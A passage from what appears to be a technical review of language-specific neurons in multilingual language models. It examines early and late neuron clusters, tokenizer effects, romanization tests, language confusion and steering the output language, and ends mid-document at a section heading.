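It is uncertain how much of this carries over to languages that the tokenizer splits heavily. Both studies draw largely on English, and Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no single-token version for comparison. In a poorly covered language, most words are always split. Because the same pieces recur throughout training, the model may join them more reliably than the pieces of an artificially split English word, but it probably also needs more layers to do so. When Llama 2 splits a Chinese character into three bytes, it has to recover the character before it can recognise a word of two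 or three characters, and Chinese has no spaces to show where the word ends.

### Small and large vocabularies

If a small vocabulary makes it easier for token detectors to pass LAPE's threshold, models with small vocabularies should have larger early clusters. The published LAPE results fit this. The vocabulary sizes are in round figures:

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Early cluster under LAPE |
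|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | No, small bumps |
| SmolLM3 | 128,000 | Weak |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | No, small bumps |
| Qwen2.5 | 152,000 | No |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | No |
| Aya Expanse | 256,000 | No, small bumps |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | No |

This is only a pattern, because none of these studies varied the vocabulary alone. All the evidence for small vocabularies comes from one family, Llama 2, which differs from the other models in many ways. The original Mistral 7B also has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its LAPE profile would be a useful second case.

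Differences in training data could explain the early cluster instead. Llama 2 trained mostly on English, while BLOOM and Aya Expanse trained on much more text in other languages. But Llama 3.1 had an even higher share of English than Llama 2 and has no clear early cluster, so the share of English can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 also trained on roughly seven times as much text as Llama 2, so its training data still included more text in other languages.

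Some results go against the pattern. Kojima and colleagues found early clusters in BLOOM and XGLM, which both have vocabularies of about 250,000 tokens. In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the choice of which feed-forward blocks to use differs most between languages in the first layers.

The results for BLOOM and XGLM may arise because both models have many early token detectors that fire too rarely to pass LAPE's activity threshold but still score well on average precision, which has no such threshold.

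Individual languages fit the pattern less well. *Language Arithmetics* reports 1,492 neurons for Tibetan in Llama 3.1, over twice the average for languages in non-Latin scripts. The tokenizer probably splits Tibetan into many pieces, which should favour early token detectors, yet Tibetan neurons are among the most concentrated in the deep layers. French also fits poorly, because it has an above-average number of neurons in the first layer of Llama 2 7B although the tokenizer covers it comparatively well.

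A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same text, once with a small vocabulary and once with a large one. Another would be to examine a byte-level model, since its input in every language is made from the same 256 possible bytes, and French and Spanish use nearly the same ones. If its first layer had neurons that fire for French but not Spanish, simple token detection would be a poor explanation.

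### Two copies of English

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made a second language from English by giving every token a duplicate with a different ID and encoding part of the training text with the duplicates. The two languages have the same grammar, meanings and word splits, but no tokens in common.

They trained small models with 12 layers on this text and on ordinary English and French. They then fed each model matching sentences in its two languages and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of corresponding tokens:

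| Training text | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English, half each | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Two copies of English, 90% and 10% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| English and French with separate vocabularies, half each | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.34 | −0.15 |

The two copies of English are least alike near the first and last layers and most alike in between. Different tokens alone can therefore produce the pattern that the three-stage explanation attributes to different languages. French, which has its own grammar and words, gives almost the same numbers as the second copy.

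Schäfer and colleagues didn't count language-specific neurons, so their experiment doesn't show that different tokens produce an early cluster. Applying LAPE to their models would test whether they do, since any neuron specific to one copy could only be responding to that copy's tokens.

The numbers also don't prove that the middle layers handle both copies together, because hidden states can have a high cosine similarity even for unrelated words. The model trained with half the text in each copy also predicted new text slightly worse than one trained on half as much text in a single copy, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 26.1 versus 25.3. If the model had fully shared what it learned between the copies, it should have done much better.

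The experiment does not support the idea that a dominant language creates an early cluster. When 90% of the text was in one copy, the hidden states in the first layer were more alike than with an even split. For English and French, the balance made little difference.

### A model that never learned the languages

Another control comes from ParsBERT, a 12-layer model trained only on Persian. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT while it processed eight other languages. They treated each number in a layer's hidden state as a unit, so their units aren't neurons in the sense used here. The language-specific units were concentrated in the second layer and the last few layers.

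ParsBERT can't have learned to encode Japanese, yet most of the selected units were for Japanese. English, French, German and Turkish had none. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese stands out because its script shares so little with ParsBERT's Persian vocabulary. The tokenizer may have replaced much of the Japanese text with its marker for unknown words, and a unit that responds to that marker would then look like a Japanese unit.

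The study found similar profiles for units that respond to parts of speech, grammatical case or gender. Case and gender are weak controls, because a unit that responds to the neuter gender can easily be a unit for German or Russian. Parts of speech are better controls, since every language in the study has nouns and verbs. Part-of-speech units were common in the earliest and upper layers and less common in between. LAPE can therefore show two clusters for properties other than language, at least in this small model, which reads text but doesn't generate it.

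### The same language in another script

Rewriting Hindi in Latin letters changes its tokens and script but keeps its words and grammar. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues used romanization to test what language-specific neurons respond to (*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, 2026). They romanized about 1,000 sentences in each of several languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They ran LAPE separately on the original and romanized texts, using two sizes each of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

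The overlap between the two lists of neurons is the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was about 0.11, and removing accents from the romanized text changed the selection again. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps the tokens but destroys the grammar, changed the selection much less, with an overlap of about 0.60 between normal and shuffled text. The neurons evidently depend far more on the written form of words than on their order.

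The shuffling result is less certain for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. Their overlap was often above 0.7, but a program that finds words by looking for spaces would leave their sentences nearly unchanged. Korean and languages written in Cyrillic do use spaces and were also very stable, so the lack of spaces can't explain the whole result.

Verma and colleagues describe the native and romanized lists as "nearly disjoint", which fits the 1B model better than the 8B one. The overlap was 0.11 in the 1B model and about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. If the two lists are equally long, this means that about 20% of the neurons on each list are also on the other in the 1B model, and about 40% in the 8B model.

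LAPE probably exaggerates the difference. It selects neurons by comparing languages, and romanization changes most of the texts being compared. A neuron that responds to English spelling may stand out when Hindi is in Devanagari, but less so when every language uses Latin letters. The English text is the same in both runs, yet some English neurons in the study appear only on the native list. These must have dropped out because the other languages' texts changed. A more informative test would keep the native Hindi list fixed and measure how often those neurons fire on romanized Hindi.

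The smaller models also handle romanized text poorly. Verma and colleagues had the models translate text into English and scored each translation by its similarity to a reference. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.58 on Hindi in its native script and 0.14 on romanized Hindi. A model that handles romanized words this poorly can't be expected to activate the same neurons for them as for words in the native script.

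Llama 3 8B did much better on romanized Russian, scoring 0.67, compared with 0.75 on Cyrillic. Verma and colleagues conclude that poor understanding can't be the only reason for the low overlap. Their argument is convincing for Russian, but the model scored only 0.14 on romanized Japanese.

### Does the difference end after the first layers?

Verma and colleagues argue that the separation between scripts is more than a side effect of tokenization, because much of it remains after the model has joined the pieces into words. A difference caused only by the tokenizer should mostly disappear by that point. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the neurons for native-script and romanized text rises in the middle of the network but peaks at only about 0.3, around layer 9.

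*The Latin Substrate* (2026) compares native-script and romanized versions of the same sentences, using hidden states averaged over each sentence. A probe could barely tell the versions apart in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones, and the similarity between the versions fell with depth. The early result is surprising, since the versions consist of largely different tokens. Still, if script mattered only at the input, one would expect the difference to shrink with depth instead of growing.

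A broader script explanation is still consistent with this evidence. Information about the script can stay in the hidden state after the model has identified the word, and it remains useful because the model usually has to continue in the same script.

Earlier studies of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models found a late cluster but no clear early one, so most of the neurons in the romanization experiments may be involved more in generating output than in processing input. The romanization results are therefore weak evidence about the early cluster. The same test on Llama 2, restricted to its first two layers, would provide much more relevant evidence.

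Serbian would be a better test language than Hindi because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a model has probably seen plenty of both. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian sentences in both scripts to study how Gemma 3 represents concepts. It examines only three or four layers of each model, so a full layer profile would need further work.

### What replacing the neurons does

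Verma and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's predictions. While a model processed English, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages for Hindi, and vice versa. The table shows perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it, so values above 1 normally mean worse predictions:

| Model | Neurons replaced | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
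| Llama 3.2 1B | On the native and romanized lists | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | On the native list only | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | On the native and romanized lists | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | On the native list only | 0.82 | 7.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | On the native and romanized lists | 0.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | On the native list only | 5.21 | 0.68 |

In the two Llama models, replacing the neurons that appear only on the native list has the larger effect. This suggests that neurons tied to a script matter more for predicting text than neurons that respond in both scripts. But the direction of the effect is inconsistent: replacing the Hindi neurons appears to greatly improve the 1B model's predictions but severely worsens the 8B model's, while the effects on English are the opposite.

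Verma and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that the 1B model often switched from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict. This explanation works only if they measured perplexity on the text the model wrote. On a fixed Hindi text, a switch to English should make the predictions worse. The results show that these neurons influence the model but are too inconsistent to show what the neurons do.

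Switching off the neurons that survived word shuffling had a clearer effect. Perplexity on Hindi rose by a factor of 2.8 in the 1B model and 4.3 in the 8B model, and the 1B model started to mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words.

### Is detokenization an alternative to encoding?

In the three-stage account of "neige", the encoding step joins the word's tokens, which is detokenization, and then moves the result towards "snow". Detokenization could therefore be the first part of encoding.

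A model that knew only French would still need to join the tokens that make up "neige". Early neurons that recognise French tokens or join them are therefore not evidence that the model maps French into a representation it shares with other languages. If such neurons explain the early cluster, it exists because a model has to recognise and join tokens even when it knows only one language. The mapping could happen later or use neurons that respond to many languages.

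Riemenschneider and Frank's results for BLOOM give some support to this explanation. In the trained model, the neurons that detect a concept in the early layers differ a lot between languages, while those in layers 10 to 17 overlap much more. BLOOM seems to recognise words separately in each language before connecting them to common concepts.

One could test this in Llama 2 by switching off the French neurons in its first two layers and comparing the effect on French words that are single tokens with the effect on those the tokenizer splits. If the model did worse only on the split words, the neurons would mainly be joining pieces. If it did worse on both, one could then check whether it still recognised the French words but no longer moved their hidden states towards those of their English translations. Only that result would tie the early cluster to encoding in the stronger sense.

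## Output vocabulary explanations of the late cluster

Nearly every model has a late cluster, including those without an early one. One possible reason is that all these models end by scoring every token in a single multilingual vocabulary. French, Chinese and English tokens share one probability distribution, so by the last layer the model has to favour the tokens of one language, however it arrived at the content.

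### Why the final hidden states must differ

The score of token $t$ is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ and the token's own vector $v_t$ in the unembedding:

$$z_t = v_t \cdot h$$

Suppose a model should answer "blanche" when asked in French what colour snow is, and "white" when asked in English. The score for "blanche" minus the score for "white" is $(v_{\text{blanche}} - v_{\text{white}}) \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and each $v$ is a word's output vector. This difference must be positive after the French question and negative after the English one, so $h$ must differ between them even though the questions mean the same thing. The same is true of any model that writes two languages, whatever its middle layers do.

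The argument doesn't establish where in the network the difference arises. Early layers could add it to the hidden state, and the running sum could carry it to the end. The argument also doesn't imply that many neurons are involved, since attention could produce the difference.

There are two plausible reasons for language-specific neurons to sit in the late layers. First, in the prompt that ends with "fleur", only the pattern of the earlier word pairs shows that a Chinese word comes next, and attention probably needs several layers to detect that pattern. Second, strongly promoting French tokens in the middle layers would make French and English hidden states less alike, so the two languages could share fewer neurons there. The second reason assumes that the model shares neurons between languages in the middle layers, which is part of what the three-stage explanation claims.

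### A neuron's effect on token scores

For a neuron $u$ with activation $n_u$ and output vector $w_u$, the direct effect on the score of token $t$ is

$$\Delta z_t = \frac{n_u \,(w_u \cdot v_t)}{s}$$

where $s$ is the scale by which a final normalization step divides the hidden state. The formula treats $s$ as fixed and leaves out anything the neuron does by way of later layers.

Imagine a late neuron that adds 2 to the score of every Chinese token and nothing to the others. In the softmax, the weight of each Chinese token then grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$. If Chinese tokens held 10% of the probability before and English tokens 90%, the new Chinese share is

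$$\frac{0.10 \times 7.39}{0.10 \times 7.39 + 0.90} \approx 0.45$$

The total probability of Chinese tokens rises from 10% to about 45% without any translation. If 花 had 6% and all other Chinese tokens together had 4%, they now have 27% and 18%. 花 is still 1.5 times as likely as the other Chinese tokens combined, because the neuron raises the probability of every Chinese token by the same factor. Something other than this neuron must have put 花 ahead of the Chinese words for "tree" and "house".

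Late neurons could translate meaning into words, as Kojima and colleagues suggest. A translating neuron would make 花 in particular more likely when the hidden state contains the idea of a flower. Late neurons could instead express a vocabulary preference, making Chinese tokens more likely in general while other parts of the model supply the content.

LAPE is much better at finding neurons with a vocabulary preference than at finding translating neurons, because its activity threshold excludes neurons that rarely fire, such as one that fires only when flowers come up. Translating neurons could therefore be common in the late layers and still be missing from the counts. However, many frequently firing neurons could specify a word jointly, so some of the neurons that LAPE does find could also be translating.

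Logit lens results are also consistent with both explanations. "Flower" would appear in the middle layers and 花 near the end if the late layers translated the word, but also if they raised the scores of Chinese tokens in general and both words already scored well. A better test would rank the Chinese tokens only against each other at every layer. If 花 already ranks first among them while "flower" ranks first overall, the late layers mainly have to select the language. If 花 outranks other Chinese tokens only in the late layers, those layers are translating.

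### Measured effects on token scores

One could compute $w_u \cdot v_t$ for every late language-specific neuron and every token, then compare the average for each language with the spread among that language's tokens. A neuron with a pure vocabulary preference would have a large difference between language averages and little spread among the tokens of its own language.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* similarly applies the unembedding to each autoencoder feature's direction and lists the tokens that the feature raises most. Language-specific features in earlier layers raised generic tokens or tokens from a mixture of languages, while those in deeper layers increasingly raised the vocabulary and word forms of a single language. This fits the explanation that the late cluster favors the vocabulary of particular languages, but the method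 is less reliable for early features because later layers can transform their output before it reaches the unembedding.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has the closest measurement for individual neurons. The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words in nine languages and estimated each neuron's contribution to the combined score of the five top-ranked next tokens. Neurons whose contributions distinguished one language's prompts from the rest appeared at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers. Neurons for concepts such as "hot" were in the early and middle layers.

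One neuron in the last layer accounts for 24% of the combined score on Hindi prompts and practically none of it on prompts in the other languages. For Arabic, the largest contribution from a single neuron is 9%, also in the last layer. The study lists the 20 strongest neurons for some languages. The last eight of the model's 32 layers contain 17 of the 20 for Arabic and 16 for Russian, but only about a quarter for English. One would expect this pattern if the model defaults to English and needs late neurons to shift its output toward other languages.

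The early neurons on these lists may respond to particular words in the prompts rather than to a language as a whole. According to an automatic description, one German neuron in the first layer fires on "Ant", which is probably the start of "Antwort" (answer) in the prompt. An English one in the same layer fires on "Answer". Each language has only six prompts, all built from one template, so a neuron that detects a word in the template looks like a perfect language detector. The measure would also assign a large contribution to a neuron that raised every token's score equally, even though such a neuron would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

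Many of the late neurons seem to favour only part of a language's vocabulary, such as Hindi conjunctions, Arabic prefixes, or Italian forms of "to be" in the neuron descriptions. In a separate test on English verb agreement, the strongest neuron just before the verb was positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so it combines language with grammar. The neuron in the worked example is too simple because the choice between "blanche" and "blanc" depends on gender as well as language. Some neurons in the late cluster probably handle the grammatical part of this choice.

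### When a model writes the wrong language

Models sometimes switch to the wrong language mid-answer, an error researchers call language confusion. These errors help separate making the right word available from choosing it, because a model may have the word available and still not choose it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined the points where Qwen3 8B could switch language by mistake. The wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of cases, but in 99% a token in the right language was among the top three. They trained a small network to read the final hidden state and predict which groups of languages the next token may come from. When they blocked Chinese, Japanese or Latin-script tokens that this network ruled out, the share of a larger Qwen3 model's translations with stray Latin text fell from 4.4% to 0.4%, without harming its performance on the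 task.

Blocking a group of tokens is an extreme version of the worked example, with minus infinity in place of plus 2. It works because the right content, in the right language, is already among the candidate tokens. But those candidates come from the final hidden state, after the late layers have run, so late neurons may have supplied the right words as well as the wrong balance between languages.

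Some of the imbalance lies in the unembedding. A token's score equals $\lVert h \rVert \cdot \lVert v_t \rVert \cdot \cos(h, v_t)$, so a token with a longer vector gets a higher score for the same positive cosine. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. Late neurons for Thai or Hebrew may therefore have to compensate for shorter token vectors, while those for English don't. Zhang and colleagues point out that vector length can't be the whole explanation, because models also confuse English with Chinese, and both have many long vectors.

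Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied an older Llama 3 8B that often answers in English. Averaged over 15 languages, only 36.5% of its answers stayed in the right language throughout. When they replaced just the first wrong-language token with the one that a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt, the share rose to 68.9%. Changing one token where the answer first switches language can apparently determine the language of the rest.

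To find the neurons involved, they measured how much each one increases the log probability of the token at which the switch happens:

$$\text{Imp}(u) = \log P(t \mid \text{with } u) - \log P(t \mid \text{without } u)$$

Unlike a raw score, this measure accounts for competing tokens. The neuron in the worked example would get a value of about 1.5 for any Chinese token, since $\ln(0.45/0.10) \approx 1.5$. The 300 most important neurons for each error were strongly concentrated in the final layers. For most languages, editing 100 neurons reduced the confusion roughly as much as multilingual tuning did.

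The concentration is partly a result of the measure, which counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output. An early neuron that causes the same change through later layers scores low. These neurons may also differ from the ones LAPE finds, because Nie and colleagues looked for neurons behind a switch that is usually to English, and LAPE finds hardly any English neurons. The editing result is better evidence that neurons influence the output language, but not that those neurons are language-specific.

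### Forcing the output language

*Language Arithmetics* tests whether the neurons that LAPE does select can change the language a model answers in. Llama 3.1 8B was asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and steered towards answering in a different one. The intervention switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the average activation of the target language's neurons to their current values. The model answered in the target language in 42% of cases with the top 1% of neurons and in 55% with the top 5%. When activation was added without switching any neurons off, these rates were 31% and 43%.

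These neurons clearly affect the output language but fall well short of controlling it. Interventions on them succeeded more often for target languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Chinese. This may be because a fixed boost is often too weak for a language that the model considers very unlikely. By the arithmetic of the worked example, raising a language from 10% of the probability to half takes an addition of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to its scores, while raising it from 0.1% takes about 6.9.

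The content of the answers changed too. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model produced an answer in German that named Germany. When asked in French for its name, it produced a Korean name in Korean. Pushing the model towards German words could be enough to produce the first answer, since "Deutschland" is a likely continuation of "Ich komme aus". But the neurons might also carry associations with a country. The six questions are a poor test of whether content is preserved, because they have no correct answers. Factual questions would be much better.

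A common alternative, steering by the difference between average activations, reached 51% with the same share of neurons. Much of the effect may therefore come from moving the hidden state in the general direction of a language, and less from exactly how the neurons are changed.

Logit lens results are consistent with the neuron counts. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, target-language tokens appear mostly in layers 25 to 30, around the peak of the late cluster. In the more multilingual Aya Expanse models, the target language is weakly present throughout and strongest near the end.

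Tamo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 32B, where the target language becomes more likely only after layer 55 of 64. In BLOOM 7B, hidden states for the same prompt in English and another language have a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers. Between layers 24 and 30, this drops to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. LAPE's late cluster in BLOOM, which has practically no early cluster, covers nearly the same layers. The number of language-specific neurons therefore rises as the hidden states separate by language, which the unembedding requires.

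Tamo and colleagues trained only the final layers of each model to answer in the requested language. Training the last layer alone worked best for BLOOM, and training the last two worked best for Qwen3. They froze the middle layers, so those layers' output for a given input could not change. The similarity between languages in the middle layers was therefore guaranteed to stay the same after training, although they report this as evidence that the change was confined to the output.

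Training also raised Qwen3's score on maths problems from 66.6% to 86.8%, so the last two layers learned more than a preference for one vocabulary. The training examples included worked reasoning, and part of the gain may come from better-organised answers.

### Attention heads that select the script

Neurons may not be the main components that set the output language. *The Latin Substrate* looked for attention heads that decide whether Llama 3.1 8B writes Hindi in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The study ran the model on the same sentence in both scripts, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured the change in

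$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{Devanagari}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in \text{Latin}} e^{z_t}$$

This is the log of the odds between two vocabularies, which the neuron in the worked example raises by exactly 2. A handful of heads between layers 20 and 30 had large effects in favour of Devanagari, on a scale that runs up to 2. The scale for effects in favour of Latin runs only to 0.3, which would raise a share of 10% to about 13%, and no small group of heads stood out.

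The study then changed the strongest heads while the model wrote answers to 70 prompts. This is how often the script switched:

| Change | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads replaced at the first token only | 36% | 4% |
| Five heads replaced at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Ten heads set to zero | 0% | 20% |

Intervening on five heads is enough to make the model write Devanagari, but only if the intervention continues throughout the answer. The preference for a script seems to need renewing at every token, which would also explain why neurons that promote a script fire often enough to pass LAPE's threshold. Most of the heads found for Hindi were also found for Arabic, and replacing them switched the script in most of the five other languages tested, including Russian and Greek.

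This result is the clearest evidence that a late component can determine the output vocabulary while the language and most of the content stay the same. The evidence is imperfect because the replacement comes from a run on the same text in the other script and could also carry information about the next word. With the ten strongest heads set to zero, the model still wrote Devanagari 80% of the time, so other components must also favour it. *The Latin Substrate* leaves open the possibility that language-specific neurons compute a signal that these heads use.

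The same study also has evidence that looks more like translation. When Llama 2 13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appear in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari characters. The model may be converting each piece from one script to the other. But the lens results include only the top-ranked token, so the Devanagari piece may already have ranked a close second.

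### Late neurons that are not about language

Neurons in the last layer can also change the balance between languages without responding to language itself. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds.

Entropy neurons have long output vectors that point in directions the unembedding maps to almost zero, so $w_u \cdot v_t$ is close to zero for every token. They act by making the hidden state longer, which increases the normalization scale $s$, shrinks all the scores and brings the token probabilities closer together. If an English token has 90% of the probability and a Chinese one 10%, their scores differ by about 2.2. Doubling $s$ halves that gap and changes the split to 75% and 25%. The Chinese token gains 15 percentage points even though the neuron doesn't specifically promote Chinese tokens, and the formula for direct effects would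 miss this gain.

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the log of its frequency in the training data. Suppose English tokens are on average 100 times as common as Chinese ones. A neuron that lowers each score by 0.4 times the log frequency would raise Chinese scores relative to English ones by about $0.4 \times \ln 100 \approx 1.8$, nearly as much as the neuron in the worked example does.

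Entropy neurons might form part of the late cluster, but Stolfo and colleagues did not study languages. A model is probably less certain in Tibetan than in English, so a neuron that responds to uncertainty could fire more on Tibetan and be mistaken for a Tibetan neuron. To meet LAPE's criterion, it would also have to fire rarely in most other languages, so entropy neurons are unlikely to make up much of the cluster. Llama 2 7B has both entropy neurons and published LAPE counts, so comparing the entropy neurons in its last layer with those LAPE identifies there would be an easy check.

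### Models with one token matrix or two

Tied models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, while untied models learn two separate matrices. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in several untied models, a token's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles. These models therefore have to change from input directions to output directions between the first layer and the last. If this change caused the late cluster, tied models should have a smaller one.

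Google's Gemma models tie their input and output embeddings and Llama 3.1 8B does not, yet both show a late cluster under LAPE. Tying may matter less than it seems to, because the shared matrix ends up suited mainly to output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo 1B, an open English-language model. After a linear adjustment, the tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 to its input matrix. This happens because the output side contributes much larger gradients to the shared matrix early in training.

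Lopardo and colleagues also found that the first layers of the tied model contribute less effectively to its predictions. This could in principle weaken an early cluster, but they did not count language-specific neurons, and untied models such as Llama 3.1 also lack a clear early cluster. Qwen3 would allow a better comparison because its 4-billion-parameter version is tied, its 8-billion-parameter version is untied, and both use the same tokenizer.

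### Translation models with a separate reader and writer

In a decoder-only model, the last layers are both the deepest and the ones that produce output, so it is hard to tell whether language-specific neurons cluster there because of depth or because of output. An encoder-decoder translation model separates the two factors because its encoder predicts no tokens. The encoder reads the source sentence and passes hidden states to the decoder, which writes the translation.

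If the output vocabulary causes the late cluster, an encoder-decoder model should have one at the end of the decoder but not at the end of the encoder. A cluster at the end of both would suggest that depth or the counting method is responsible. This comparison would not separate translation from vocabulary preference as explanations, since both predict a cluster at the end of the decoder. However, encoder-decoder models could help test whether the late cluster exists because models work out the output language late. Multilingual translation models usually give the decoder a target-language tag at the start, so it doesn't have to infer the language from context. If late inference explains the cluster, it should be weaker or begin earlier in such a decoder.

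The published neuron profiles come from decoder models, so this is still a prediction. The closest result comes from ParsBERT, the Persian encoder, which has a group of mostly Japanese units in its late layers. This suggests that some late selectivity is unrelated to choosing an output language.

### Decoding, and why the late cluster replicates

The output vocabulary explanation overlaps with the decoding explanation, because a decoding stage has to choose a vocabulary. They differ in what we can infer from the late cluster about the rest of the model. If its neurons translate, there must be a more abstract representation for them to translate from. If they mostly favour one language's tokens and word forms, the cluster would exist whether the content reached them as a language-neutral concept, as English, or as French and English side by side.

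The evidence favours the view that the neurons LAPE counts mainly handle vocabulary and grammar. They fire too often to be producing individual words, and the largest measured contributions come from neurons tied to one language's function words and grammatical forms. Experiments with blocked tokens and attention heads show that language choice can change while most of the content stays the same. The same layers may well translate individual words too, but with neurons that fire too rarely for LAPE to count.

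The output vocabulary accounts for the rise in language-specific neurons in the last layers, but their scarcity in the middle layers needs a separate explanation. A model with entirely separate French and English neurons in every layer would have no such scarcity, yet it would also end with different hidden states for "blanche" and "white".

The output vocabulary explanation offers a good reason why the late cluster replicates better than the early one. At the input, the embedding already gives French and Japanese tokens different vectors, and the early layers can process them with neurons that many languages share, as Tezuka and Inoue found. At the output, every model has to separate the languages again, and training directly penalises each token in the wrong language. The counting method widens the difference. A neuron that favours French tokens is useful at nearly every position in a French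 text, whatever the size of the vocabulary, so it easily passes an activity threshold. An early neuron that detects only a few French tokens often doesn't, especially in a model with a large vocabulary.

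## What the middle layers share and what they keep of each language

The simplest explanation for why the middle layers have few language-specific neurons is that these layers process every language in much the same way. Several kinds of experiment that don't involve counting neurons support this. Other experiments show that a text's language can be identified from the hidden states of any layer. Both findings can be true, although they seem to conflict.

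### Translations become more alike, then less

Tang and colleagues gave the 70B Llama 2 the same open-ended questions in several languages. For each layer, they represented every text as one vector and averaged the cosine similarity between translations over all pairs of languages. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then falls gradually to a small value, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the number of language-specific neurons. They use this as part of their evidence for the encode, process and decode explanation.

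The opposite shapes of the two curves don't show that one causes the other. Tezuka and Inoue's results suggest that most of the neurons that move text into a shared space respond to many languages. The similarity curve covers only translations, and unrelated sentences may become more alike too. Subtracting the average similarity of unrelated sentences in each layer would show how much of the rise comes from shared meaning.

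Tang and colleagues also tested which language the others lie closest to. They computed the average vector $v_k$ of all texts in language $k$ and used it to move each text's vector $h_k$ to a target language $c$:

$$\hat{h}_k = h_k - v_k + v_c$$

They then measured how similar the moved vectors were to real translations in language $c$. In Llama 2, the match was clearly closest when the target was English. In the largest BLOOM, several target languages gave close matches, including English and Chinese. The shared space therefore seems to lie near the languages that dominate the training data. The formula represents each language as a fixed vector added to every text, regardless of topic.

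### English, or concepts close to English

For the prompt that ends in "fleur", the logit lens shows "flower" before 花. This could mean that the model translates into English first, or that it works with concepts that happen to lie near English words. Wendler and colleagues tried to separate these by measuring how much of the hidden state has to do with the next token at all. Their measure, token energy, is the square root of

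$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \cos^2(h, v_t)}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(v_s, v_t)}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the hidden state and $v_t$ is the output vector of token $t$. The top line measures how closely $h$ points towards the output vectors on average, and the bottom line measures how closely those vectors point towards each other. For translation into Chinese in the 70B Llama 2, they found three phases:

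| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

An uncertainty of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the lens gives almost no information in the first half of the network.

Wendler and colleagues argue that if the model had simply translated into English, its hidden state in layers 41 to 70 would point strongly towards English tokens. The low token energy suggests that most of the state holds something else, such as the context and the target language. They conclude that these layers work with concepts, and that English words lie closer to those concepts because so much of the training data was in English.

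The softmax makes a small preference for English look like dominance. If the logit for "flower" is only 3 higher than the logit for 花, the odds are $e^3$, or about 20, to 1, so the lens gives nearly all the probability to English. This supports the view that the concepts merely lean towards English.

The argument from token energy is weaker than it looks, though. Token energy in layers 41 to 70 might also be low when a model answers an English question in English, because those layers are still far from the output. If so, low energy couldn't rule out that the model was working in English. Measuring token energy on prompts entirely in English would settle this.

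The tokenizer may account for part of the detour through English. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese rose with or before English, while for the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and even fewer of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is smaller when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

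These phases don't match the neuron counts for the same model well. LAPE finds the fewest language-specific neurons in layers 5 to 47, and in most of those layers the lens shows no language. The English-led phase includes layer 60, where the counts for French, Spanish and Indonesian are high. So the layers that supposedly hold language-neutral concepts already contain many neurons that prefer one language. Perhaps the model prepares to select the output language there while it is still computing the content. "The middle layers" in the lens studies and "the middle layers" in the neuron counts are largely different layers.

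### Moving concepts between prompts

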